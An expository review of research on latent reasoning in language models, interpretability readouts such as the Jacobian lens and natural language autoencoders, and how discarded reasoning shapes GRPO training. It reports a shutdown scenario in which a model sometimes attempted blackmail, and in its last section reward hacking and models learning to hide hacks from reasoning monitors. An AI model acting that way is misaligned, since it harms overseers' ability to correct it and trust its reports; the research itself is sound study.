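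Kshirsagar describes tests of a latent model called Switch on math problems that it had solved using its latent steps. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros reduced accuracy from 100 to 33.3 percent, skipping the steps lowered it by 19 points, and substituting random vectors lowered it by 9.5. The order is similar to that in the chess study, but here the loss from random vectors suggests that the vectors' content mattered somewhat. Part of this loss may come from the choice of problems, because accuracy that starts at 100 percent can only fall.

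Li, Bai and colleagues likewise found that setting one latent step to zero changed about 10 to 20 percent of answers to school mathematics problems in several models, and more in some. For common-sense questions, it mostly changed less than 10 percent of answers. The chess results show that zeroing alone is a poor test, because zeros can ruin a model's output even when the content they replace doesn't matter.

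### Turning latent steps back into words

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) converted latent steps into token scores to look for whole solutions in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their six latent steps. On ProsQA and a second logic test, the models rarely needed any of them to reach their usual answer. On school mathematics problems, the models generally needed half to two thirds of the steps, so the researchers looked for solutions only there.

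In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. A program started from the answer, 70, and checked whether 30 and 40 were among the ten highest-scoring tokens at earlier latent steps. It then looked for the numbers multiplied to get each of those, either at still earlier steps or in the question. The table shows how often the program found a complete valid solution.

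| Search | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, using numbers from the question | 93% | 71% |
| Correct answers, using latent steps alone | 65% | 8% |
| Correct answers, best of five solutions to other problems | 7% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, using numbers from the question | 36% | 24% |

The low rate for solutions to other problems shows that the method doesn't find a solution in just any list of tokens. CODI's low rate from latent steps alone suggests that it stores intermediate results but rarely copies numbers from the question. Longer solutions were harder to find. For correct answers that took five steps, the rate was 38 percent for Coconut and 20 percent for CODI, though there were few such problems.

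The wrong answers show that latent steps can contain an alternative solution that the model doesn't write out. In nearly half of these cases, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens when the model gave its wrong one. In some, the steps leading to the right answer were also readable, but a mistaken set of steps had higher scores. This doesn't show that the model compared the two solutions. The program also needs the valid solutions in advance, so it can only confirm an expected line of reasoning.

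### Latent reasoning in leading models

The models in these experiments had at most about 32 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reasoning text that they encrypt or summarise, so their models reason at least partly in words. Some may also use latent steps.

Latent reasoning is harder to train than written reasoning. In Coconut, n latent steps require n + 1 sequential passes through the model. Reinforcement learning usually changes the probabilities of the tokens a model chose, but a latent step has no such token. Kshirsagar cites two attempts in which reinforcement learning brought no significant gain, one with a looped model called Ouro and one with a Coconut-style model. Switch partly avoids the problem by using ordinary tokens to mark where each latent stretch begins and ends, so reinforcement learning can adjust when the model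 reasons in vectors.

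## Reading unwritten reasoning from a model's activations

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions in latent steps by converting each vector into token scores and keeping the ten highest. The same approach works on the hidden states of ordinary models, and newer tools turn those states into whole sentences. All of these tools need the model's activations. Anyone can record these from an open model, but outsiders can get them from a closed one only if the company provides them.

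### Probes and the logit lens

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. To test whether the model in the odd-numbers example represented the shortcut of squaring 50, they would first have to think of the shortcut themselves, then train a probe on many hidden states that they already knew did or didn't represent it.

The logit lens needs neither labels nor a guess. It treats a hidden state h from a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

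> scores = W_U × norm(h)

A model normally uses the matrix W_U to turn its final hidden state into a score for every token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got such a list from layer 62 of Qwen2.5-Coder by applying W_U to the hidden state there. The method works because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a late hidden state already resembles the final one. In earlier layers, the list often makes no sense, because the model may represent a word such as "spider" in a direction that W_U wouldn't convert into that word.

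### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that corrects for such differences between layers (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). It estimates which words a model would become more likely to write, now or later, if a hidden state changed slightly.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes by a tiny amount. Gurnee and colleagues ran a model on 1,000 prompts that resembled its original training text. For each layer ℓ, they computed how the hidden state at position t affects the final hidden state at t and at every later position t′. They then averaged the tables:

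> J_ℓ = average, over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a new hidden state, one multiplies it by this average table and applies the model's usual last step:

> lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers, the hidden state was (2, 1), and J_ℓ turned it into (1, 6). Without the rescaling, each token's score is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the state.

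| Token | Token's row in W_U | Logit lens score, from (2, 1) | J-lens score, from (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | (0, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| "web" | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 4 |
| "the" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The J-lens ranks "spider" first and the logit lens ranks it last. The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely. Averaging across a thousand unrelated prompts leaves mostly the tendency to say "spider". An older method called the tuned lens also fits a correction for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the steps before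 it.

### Swapping words that the model never wrote

The J-lens also gives every token a direction in each layer, which researchers can use to change the hidden states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was high on the J-lens's list in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden states and left the rest of each state unchanged, the answer changed to "6".

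They repeated this on 50 questions with one unstated step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unstated steps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the effect doesn't come simply from the "ant" direction containing some of "6", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

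A swap can also change a plan. After "The soldier marched into the night", the list at the start of the next line included "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The planned word had also affected the word before it, changing "coming" to "morning", which is better evidence of planning than a changed rhyme alone.

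The directions the lens finds make up a small part of a model's hidden states but have a large effect on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for unstated concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they stopped the swap from indirectly changing the lens directions.

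Suppressing the directions shows which tasks depend on them. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest directions, except those for words the model was about to write. At the highest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to almost zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and find answers in a passage. On school mathematics problems, suppression hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, as one would expect if the model doesn't have to hold a step internally once it has written it down.

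Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a few thoughts at a time become available to the whole brain. The workspace they found in Claude is small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared near the top of the readout at any comma, even counting all the workspace layers together. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared within a few words. An approach that a model drops may vanish from the readout just as quickly. The hidden states from earlier tokens would still be in the cache, so the approach's absence from the readout at the current token doesn't show that no trace of it remains.

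### Assessments and thoughts that stay off the page

Many of the listed words are assessments that the model hasn't written. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that sentence, the top words in Claude were "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With 1,000 milligrams, they were "safely", "safe" and "maximum". Before Claude was trained as an assistant, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

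Other readouts show calculations. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The calculation didn't appear in the sentence it wrote, but partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", and in the last layers to the rest of the word.

In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lists contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for words about tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The unwritten recognition that the scenario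 was artificial therefore affected what the model did, though in most runs it still refused for ethical reasons.

The model was worse at keeping a thought out of its activations than out of its text. When it was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting, it copied every word correctly, but "bridge" and "damn" both appeared near the top of the list. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 40 concepts, and the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. The table shows how often two other kinds of word reached the top five at some point in the copied sentence.

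| Instruction and model | Words beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
|---|---|---|
| Don't think about it, Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% |
| Don't think about it, before assistant training | 17% | 30% |
| Think about it, either model | 0% | 0% |

The model may have noticed its failure and been annoyed, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself may bring up these words. The trials can't easily separate the two explanations because suppression failed in almost all of them, leaving hardly any successes for comparison. A test with prompts that sometimes succeed could separate them. One candidate is telling models to "ignore" a concept, which in Gurnee and colleagues' results kept it off the list more often than telling them not to think about it.

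### What the lens misses

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which someone has to recognise as one concept. Other multi-token concepts may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by building a direction for a whole phrase from its text and comparing that direction with the hidden state.

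The list also leaves out how concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has, or that it is about to reject that answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do contain such content and the lens fails to read it. Some lists in later layers make no sense either.

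Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation and reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he reproduced its main claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some questions, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unstated step, so the evidence for two separate steps was weaker there. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. Ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough to fit it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers an interactive version of the lens for a Qwen model, with the spider question as an example.

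### Tools that describe activations in sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of words can't. One approach is an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced another that doesn't need a question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

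> loss = average of |h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|²

Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. After full training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the hidden states. The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, even false text. The explanations usually get the theme right but contain invented details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

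Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. The explanation of the model's hidden state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited explanations and added the difference to the model's state at the end of that line. The steering worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

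*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the usual objection to such tools, that the verbalizer might just guess the surrounding text and comment on that. It used models trained to conceal a secret word. When three models with different secrets processed the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers, so it can't have got them from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and recovered the secret from most of the models tested.

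Explanations can also make information easier to extract. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to name attributes such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given explanations of its activations than when given the essay.

But none of these results proves that a particular sentence in an explanation is correct. Suppose the tool explains a state as the model's belief that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark. Making the prompt more realistic would change the explanation in either case. The checks can show that the tool has found a real difference between states, but not that it has described the difference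 correctly.

### Steering reasoning by editing explanations

In November 2026, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited explanations to shorten a model's reasoning. He trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B and took one correct solution to a competition problem. At 35 paragraph breaks, the next paragraph began with "Wait", "But" or a similar word. The explanation of the state at each break ended with a prediction of what would come next, such as "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the derivation would continue, then rebuilt both versions:

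> difference = reconstructor(edited explanation) − reconstructor(original explanation)

He scaled the 35 differences to the same length and averaged them to get a single direction, N, also of length 1. During later problems, the method adds N to the hidden state h at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens or so:

> new h = h + α × |h| × N

With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. The autoencoder is no longer needed at this stage.

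Single edits to the explanation had roughly the effect their wording suggested. Right before a "Wait", 96.5 percent of continuations began with doubt. Editing the explanation lowered this to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 94.1 percent. At ordinary breaks, editing the explanation to predict doubt raised the rate of doubt from 8.8 to 35.1 percent.

Vitenko then tested whether reasoning is still useful once a model seems to have its answer. On 387 questions, he asked the model for an answer at each paragraph break until four answers in a row matched. From that point, the model continued in one of four ways.

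| After the answer settled | Accuracy compared with thinking normally |
|---|---|
| Think normally | – |
| Return the settled answer | −13.7 points |
| End the reasoning and let the model write its answer | −3.9 points |
| Keep thinking with VERS | −0.3 points |

VERS cut this later thinking by 75 percent. The interval around its accuracy change runs from −3.2 to +2.7 points, so it could still lower accuracy somewhat. The other rows show that an answer can stay the same four times in a row and still be wrong when more reasoning would correct it. A readout of a settled answer therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the trace is unnecessary.

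VERS works less well on problems where checking matters more. Over whole solutions, it reduced token use by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.8 points on the GSM8K test of school mathematics. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by between 3.2 and 7.0 points across four model sizes. A probe could predict fairly well whether a useful check was about to start (AUC 0.84), but neither of Vitenko's two attempts at steering more selectively gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length.

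The experiment is better evidence about steering than about reading. Vitenko didn't test whether the explanations had to come from the model's activations, so hand-written sentences about doubting and continuing might have produced a similar direction. On reasoning traces, the autoencoder captured only 30 percent of the variance, half as much as on ordinary text. One explanation quoted a sentence that wasn't in the trace, though it was close in meaning to what the model had written.

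### Readable without being used

A readout can be correct but describe something that has no influence on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish text and then name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list in all three cases. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the named author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish after the swap, so it must have relied on some other representation of the language.

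The same gap can arise in logic. Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) compare how language models represent logical validity with how they behave in *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, which *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) cites. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. "All roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds plausible but is invalid, because the flowers that fade might not be roses.

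A model may use the information that lets a probe pick out valid arguments, even if the model's own judgements are no better than chance. Suppose it gives valid arguments a 90 percent probability of being valid and invalid ones 70 percent. If it always picks the likelier answer, it will call every argument valid and be right half the time on a balanced test, even though its probabilities distinguish the two kinds. To test whether the model uses the representation, one has to change it and see whether those probabilities move. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) did this and found that steering along directions for validity and plausibility changed models' judgements. Without written reasoning, the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models in that study scored between 81 and 91 percent, well above chance.

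*Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether Google's Gemma shares the human bias of taking different risks after paper losses than after realised ones. The researchers could read the relevant condition from the model's hidden states, but steering along the direction they had found did not control its choices.

An intervention can also succeed where a probe fails, so a failed probe doesn't rule out a representation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on the experiments that copied a state from written reasoning into a prompt asking only for the answer. It trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer when copied. On multistep arithmetic, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.88, although the model was right only 0.4 percent of the time without written reasoning. On a task about causal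 judgements, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52, but steering with directions built from the same kind of states raised the model's accuracy to 86 percent, higher than with written reasoning.

### Controls for a readout

Several controls help to tell what a readout is evidence of:

- Test the probe on labels it hasn't seen, as in the passcode experiment. A probe that has learned to recognise a few particular answers may fail on new ones.
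- Read positions before the event, as the same experiment did with the memento written before the passcode appeared. If the event is a choice by the model instead of a random passcode, early success isn't necessarily a flaw, because the text may have made the choice predictable.
- Read another model's states as it processes the same text, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma. The other model should be at least as capable as the first.
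- Give the visible text to a good reader. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether answers would turn out correct before the model had stated them. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text and 0.64 for a classifier that counted words. But a language model trained to read the same text was a stronger reader than that classifier, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every reader of the text.
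- Change the state, and compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared patching a model's hidden states with editing its written reasoning. Qwen3-4B had to follow chains of two to six lookups, and the researchers patched the hidden states of each step it had written to try to produce a particular new answer. This worked for 76.9 percent of steps, compared with 11.3 percent when they patched random positions. Editing the text of the same steps worked for 88.2 percent. Editing makes the written steps look more important than patching does, because it changes what the model reads as well as the state it had computed.

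*Before the Choice* shows why a text baseline matters when probing for rejected alternatives. A model chose between two actions, and a probe was used to decode an intermediate result of the action it hadn't chosen. The probe's paired accuracy was 2 percent. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5 percent, so even a more accurate probe might only have been picking up clues in the text. A follow-up used a probe that could decode the continuation the model had chosen, but found no additional signal for the one it hadn't.

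### A test for an abandoned branch

These controls can be combined to test whether an abandoned branch persists beyond its own text. In the odd-numbers example, the question would be whether the tokens after "Wait" still carry the running total from the first attempt. An experiment could work like this:

1. Write two versions of the trace that differ only in the last addition of the branch. One ends in "9 + 7 = 16" and the other skips a number and ends in "9 + 9 = 18". The later text, including the switch to pairing, is the same in both.
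2. Run the model over both versions and save the keys and values of the later text.
3. Stop all further tokens from attending to the branch, without changing any positions. Only the vectors of the later text can now carry the total forward.
4. Ask what total the first attempt had reached, and record the probabilities of 16 and 18.
5. In the trace that contained 16, replace the later text's keys and values with those from the other version, and ask again.

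The researchers would repeat this on several hundred problems, choosing traces regardless of whether they end in the right answer. *SCIT* (2026), which patches the caches of latent reasoning models, uses a measure that would fit here:

> shift = [log P(18) − log P(16)] after the swap − [log P(18) − log P(16)] before it

Suppose the swap changes P(16) from 0.4 to 0.1 and P(18) from 0.1 to 0.4. With natural logarithms, the shift is 1.39 − (−1.39), or about 2.8. If the later vectors carry no information about the total, the shift should be close to zero.

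*SCIT* also includes random changes of matched size, which here could mean adding a random vector as large as the difference between the two versions. Researchers could also train a probe to read the digits of the total from the model's activations on the later text, then test it on totals left out of its training. Someone who reads only the later text can't do better than chance, because the words are identical in both versions.

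| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The swap moves answers towards 18, and random changes don't | The branch persists in the later vectors, and the model can use it |
| The probe reads the total, but the swap has no more effect than random changes | The branch persists, but the model doesn't use it to answer this question |
| The probe and the swap both fail, although the model answers correctly when it can see the branch | Evidence against persistence in the later vectors |
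| The model can't answer even when it can see the branch | The test is uninformative |

If a second model's states reveal the total just as well after it reads the same trace, the information comes from having the branch in the context rather than from having written it. The branch would still persist, but it would not be private to the model that wrote it.

A direct question may draw out information that the model would otherwise ignore, so a second version of the test should let the model continue reasoning instead. This example is unsuitable for that because the pairing method doesn't need the old total. Logic puzzles would work better, because *ARBOR* found that abandoned results contributed to the final answer more often in them. One version of the abandoned branch could place Anna in the second house and the other in the third. If swapping the later vectors between the two versions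 changes Anna's house in the final answer more often than random changes do, the abandoned branch is still affecting the answer.

The number of puzzles needed depends on the size of the effect. If the swap moves Anna in 15 percent of 400 puzzles and random changes do so in 5 percent of another 400, the standard error of the difference is:

> √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

The 10-point difference would be almost five times this standard error. With 40 puzzles in each group, the difference would be only about 1.5 times the standard error, so failing to find an effect would be little evidence against one. Even a convincing negative result would apply only to the later vectors, because in ordinary use the model can also attend to the branch itself.

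## Discarded reasoning in training

A branch in the cache lasts only as long as the cache, but training has longer-lasting effects because it changes the weights. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many chains of reasoning that no user sees and that developers can delete after use. The resulting changes to the weights remain and can affect every later conversation.

### How a rejected chain changes the weights

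Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the usual procedure for problems with checkable answers. The model answers the same problem several times, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded chains more likely. A widely used rule for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath. It compares each chain with the others in its group:

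> advantage = (the chain's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the odd-numbers question four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Chain | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, answers 2,500 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
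| Third, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The software then changes the weights in this direction:

> update = average over the group of (advantage × gradient of log P(chain))

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly raises the chain's probability. When the advantage is negative, the update moves the weights in the opposite direction, so training on a wrong chain makes its steps less likely.

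The probability of a chain is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the effect splits up token by token. At each position, the update pushes the scores like this:

> token that the chain used: advantage × (1 − its probability)
>
> any other token: −advantage × that token's probability

In this example, the model could write "Wait", "16" or "But" at a certain point, and the second chain wrote "16". The table shows the effect of this chain alone, using a step far larger than in real training.

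| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 60% | +0.35 | 73.5% |
| "16" | 30% | −0.40 | 17.3% |
| "But" | 10% | +0.06 | 9.2% |

Most of the probability that "16" loses goes to "Wait", which the model already favoured. "But" becomes slightly less likely even though its score rises, because the score of "Wait" rises more. In practice, the software can't adjust these three scores separately, because it changes weights that the model uses in every context. A penalty on one problem can therefore also make similar steps less likely on others.

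GRPO gives every token in a chain the same advantage. If the first chain is the trace quoted at the start, its abandoned additions get the same +1.73 as the pairing that worked. Training can therefore encourage a model to begin with an approach it will drop. It also penalizes correct steps in a chain that ends in a wrong answer. However, the four advantages add up to zero, so if all the chains open with the same words, their effects on those words cancel out.

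Not every rejected chain leaves a mark. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. The only remaining push comes from a separate term in standard GRPO, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is all right or all wrong is:

> p^G + (1 − p)^G

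If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, there is about a 66 percent chance that all eight answers in a group will fail. Most of the failed reasoning on the hardest problems would therefore have no effect on training through the advantage. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would produce no advantage.

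### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from its failures. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from wrong answers, each of which received a reward of −1, and another learned only from right answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

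| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training only on wrong answers gave almost the same first-attempt accuracy as GRPO and did not reduce the range of problems the model could eventually solve. Training only on right answers did reduce that range, probably because it concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less informative, because the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 percent is only two of the 30 problems.

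The improvement from penalising a wrong step depends on how probable the right step already was, because the penalty doesn't indicate which step is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong step a probability of 50 percent, the right step 40 percent and another wrong step 10 percent. Suppressing the first step raises the right one to at least 80 percent. If the right step instead starts at 1 percent and the other wrong step at 49 percent, the right step rises to 2 percent at most.

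A second model, Qwen3-4B, fits this explanation. It can answer with or without reasoning at length first, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained it in the mode without long reasoning. Trained only by penalizing wrong answers, it solved 94.0 percent of MATH problems on the first attempt, close to the 94.5 percent it reached in its reasoning mode without this training. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have made an existing ability available in a mode where the model rarely used it. Both Qwen models were already strong at mathematics, so the method may work less well on models that start out weaker.

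Training a model to imitate wrong chains can help too, although this raises their probabilities instead of lowering them. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 responses from an open DeepSeek-R1 dataset, all with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version by 31.67 percent on AIME 2024, and fell 5 to 10 percent short of a version trained on the same number of correct responses. The wrong responses often contained self-reflection and alternative approaches, and the model could learn these habits even though the final answers were wrong.

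These results show that "negative sample" is a rather loose category. It includes long chains with one mistake near the end, which contain many steps worth keeping, and badly formatted answers, which may contain nothing useful about the problem. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models learn more from plausible failures. It uses reinforcement learning with a reversed goal, training a model to produce coherent, properly formatted reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

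### A changed tendency or a stored chain

After an update, a model may be less likely to add odd numbers one by one. The update has changed the probabilities of certain steps, but this doesn't imply that the model has stored the text of the rejected chain in a way that would let someone get the model to reproduce it. Thousands of different chains could have caused much the same change.

The experiments on wrong answers are good evidence that training changed the models' dispositions, since the models behaved differently on problems they hadn't trained on. They are not evidence that the models can retrieve the chains. A penalty also makes retrieval harder, because the model becomes less likely to produce the penalized chain when sampled. The weights might still hold details of that chain. Although the checker supplies only one bit per answer, right or wrong, the software computes the update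 from every token in the chain, so the update can depend on the chain's exact wording.

The closest evidence that models store text from training concerns the training questions and answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public data. Given only the opening of its usual prompt format, the model generated 100,000 samples, some of which repeated training questions and answers word for word. In one example, it also wrote a reasoning trace between the question and the answer. The public dataset never included the reasoning traces from training, so this trace could not be compared with them.

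Even the repeated questions may predate the reinforcement learning. The original model, Qwen 2.5, could have memorised them from the web, and the later training could have only made them easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found a similar effect with email addresses. They trained three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, on harmless facts without personal information. Afterwards the models revealed more of the addresses they had already memorised, and the largest model leaked the most.

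To test whether a model stores rejected chains, researchers could save the chains and train two copies of the model, leaving a random half of the chains out of one copy's updates. They would then give both copies the first part of each chain and compare the probabilities each copy assigns to the rest. If the copies differed more on the omitted chains than on newly sampled chains with the same mistakes, the weights would hold something specific to the rejected text. An unusually low probability would be evidence of this, as would an unusually high one. This result would show only that the chains had detectably changed the weights, and researchers would still have to recover the text to show that it was retrievable.

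### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

In the cases described so far, the reward depends only on the answer. If a penalty also depends on the written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by writing something different while behaving the same way.

Suppose a coding model can pass a test by a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected output, and the checker doesn't notice. Researchers call this reward hacking. The shortcut earns a reward of 1, but mentioning it in the reasoning costs 0.5. In an invented group of four chains, the advantages would be:

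| Chain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −0.90 |
| Another honest attempt that fails | 0 | −0.90 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1.51 |

The update favours both shortcuts over honest failure, and it favours the shortcut the model doesn't write about five times as strongly as the one it does. Here, the penalty meant to discourage cheating mostly discourages the model from writing about it.

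Something similar happened at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts fell on a model's written reasoning by accident. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The run was small and not part of any production model, so Argon itself did not come out of it. Over the course of training:

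- the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61 percent
- features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 percent more common
- the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the second figure is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, although the first figure alone would suggest that the model was cheating less. Of these, the hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. By this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but wrote much less about them.

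In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although comparing two runs can't rule out other differences. OpenAI had found the same problem in a 2025 experiment, in which a model penalised for writing that it intended to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

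Anthropic has accidentally trained against written reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding this, citing how openly its o3 model wrote about misbehaving.

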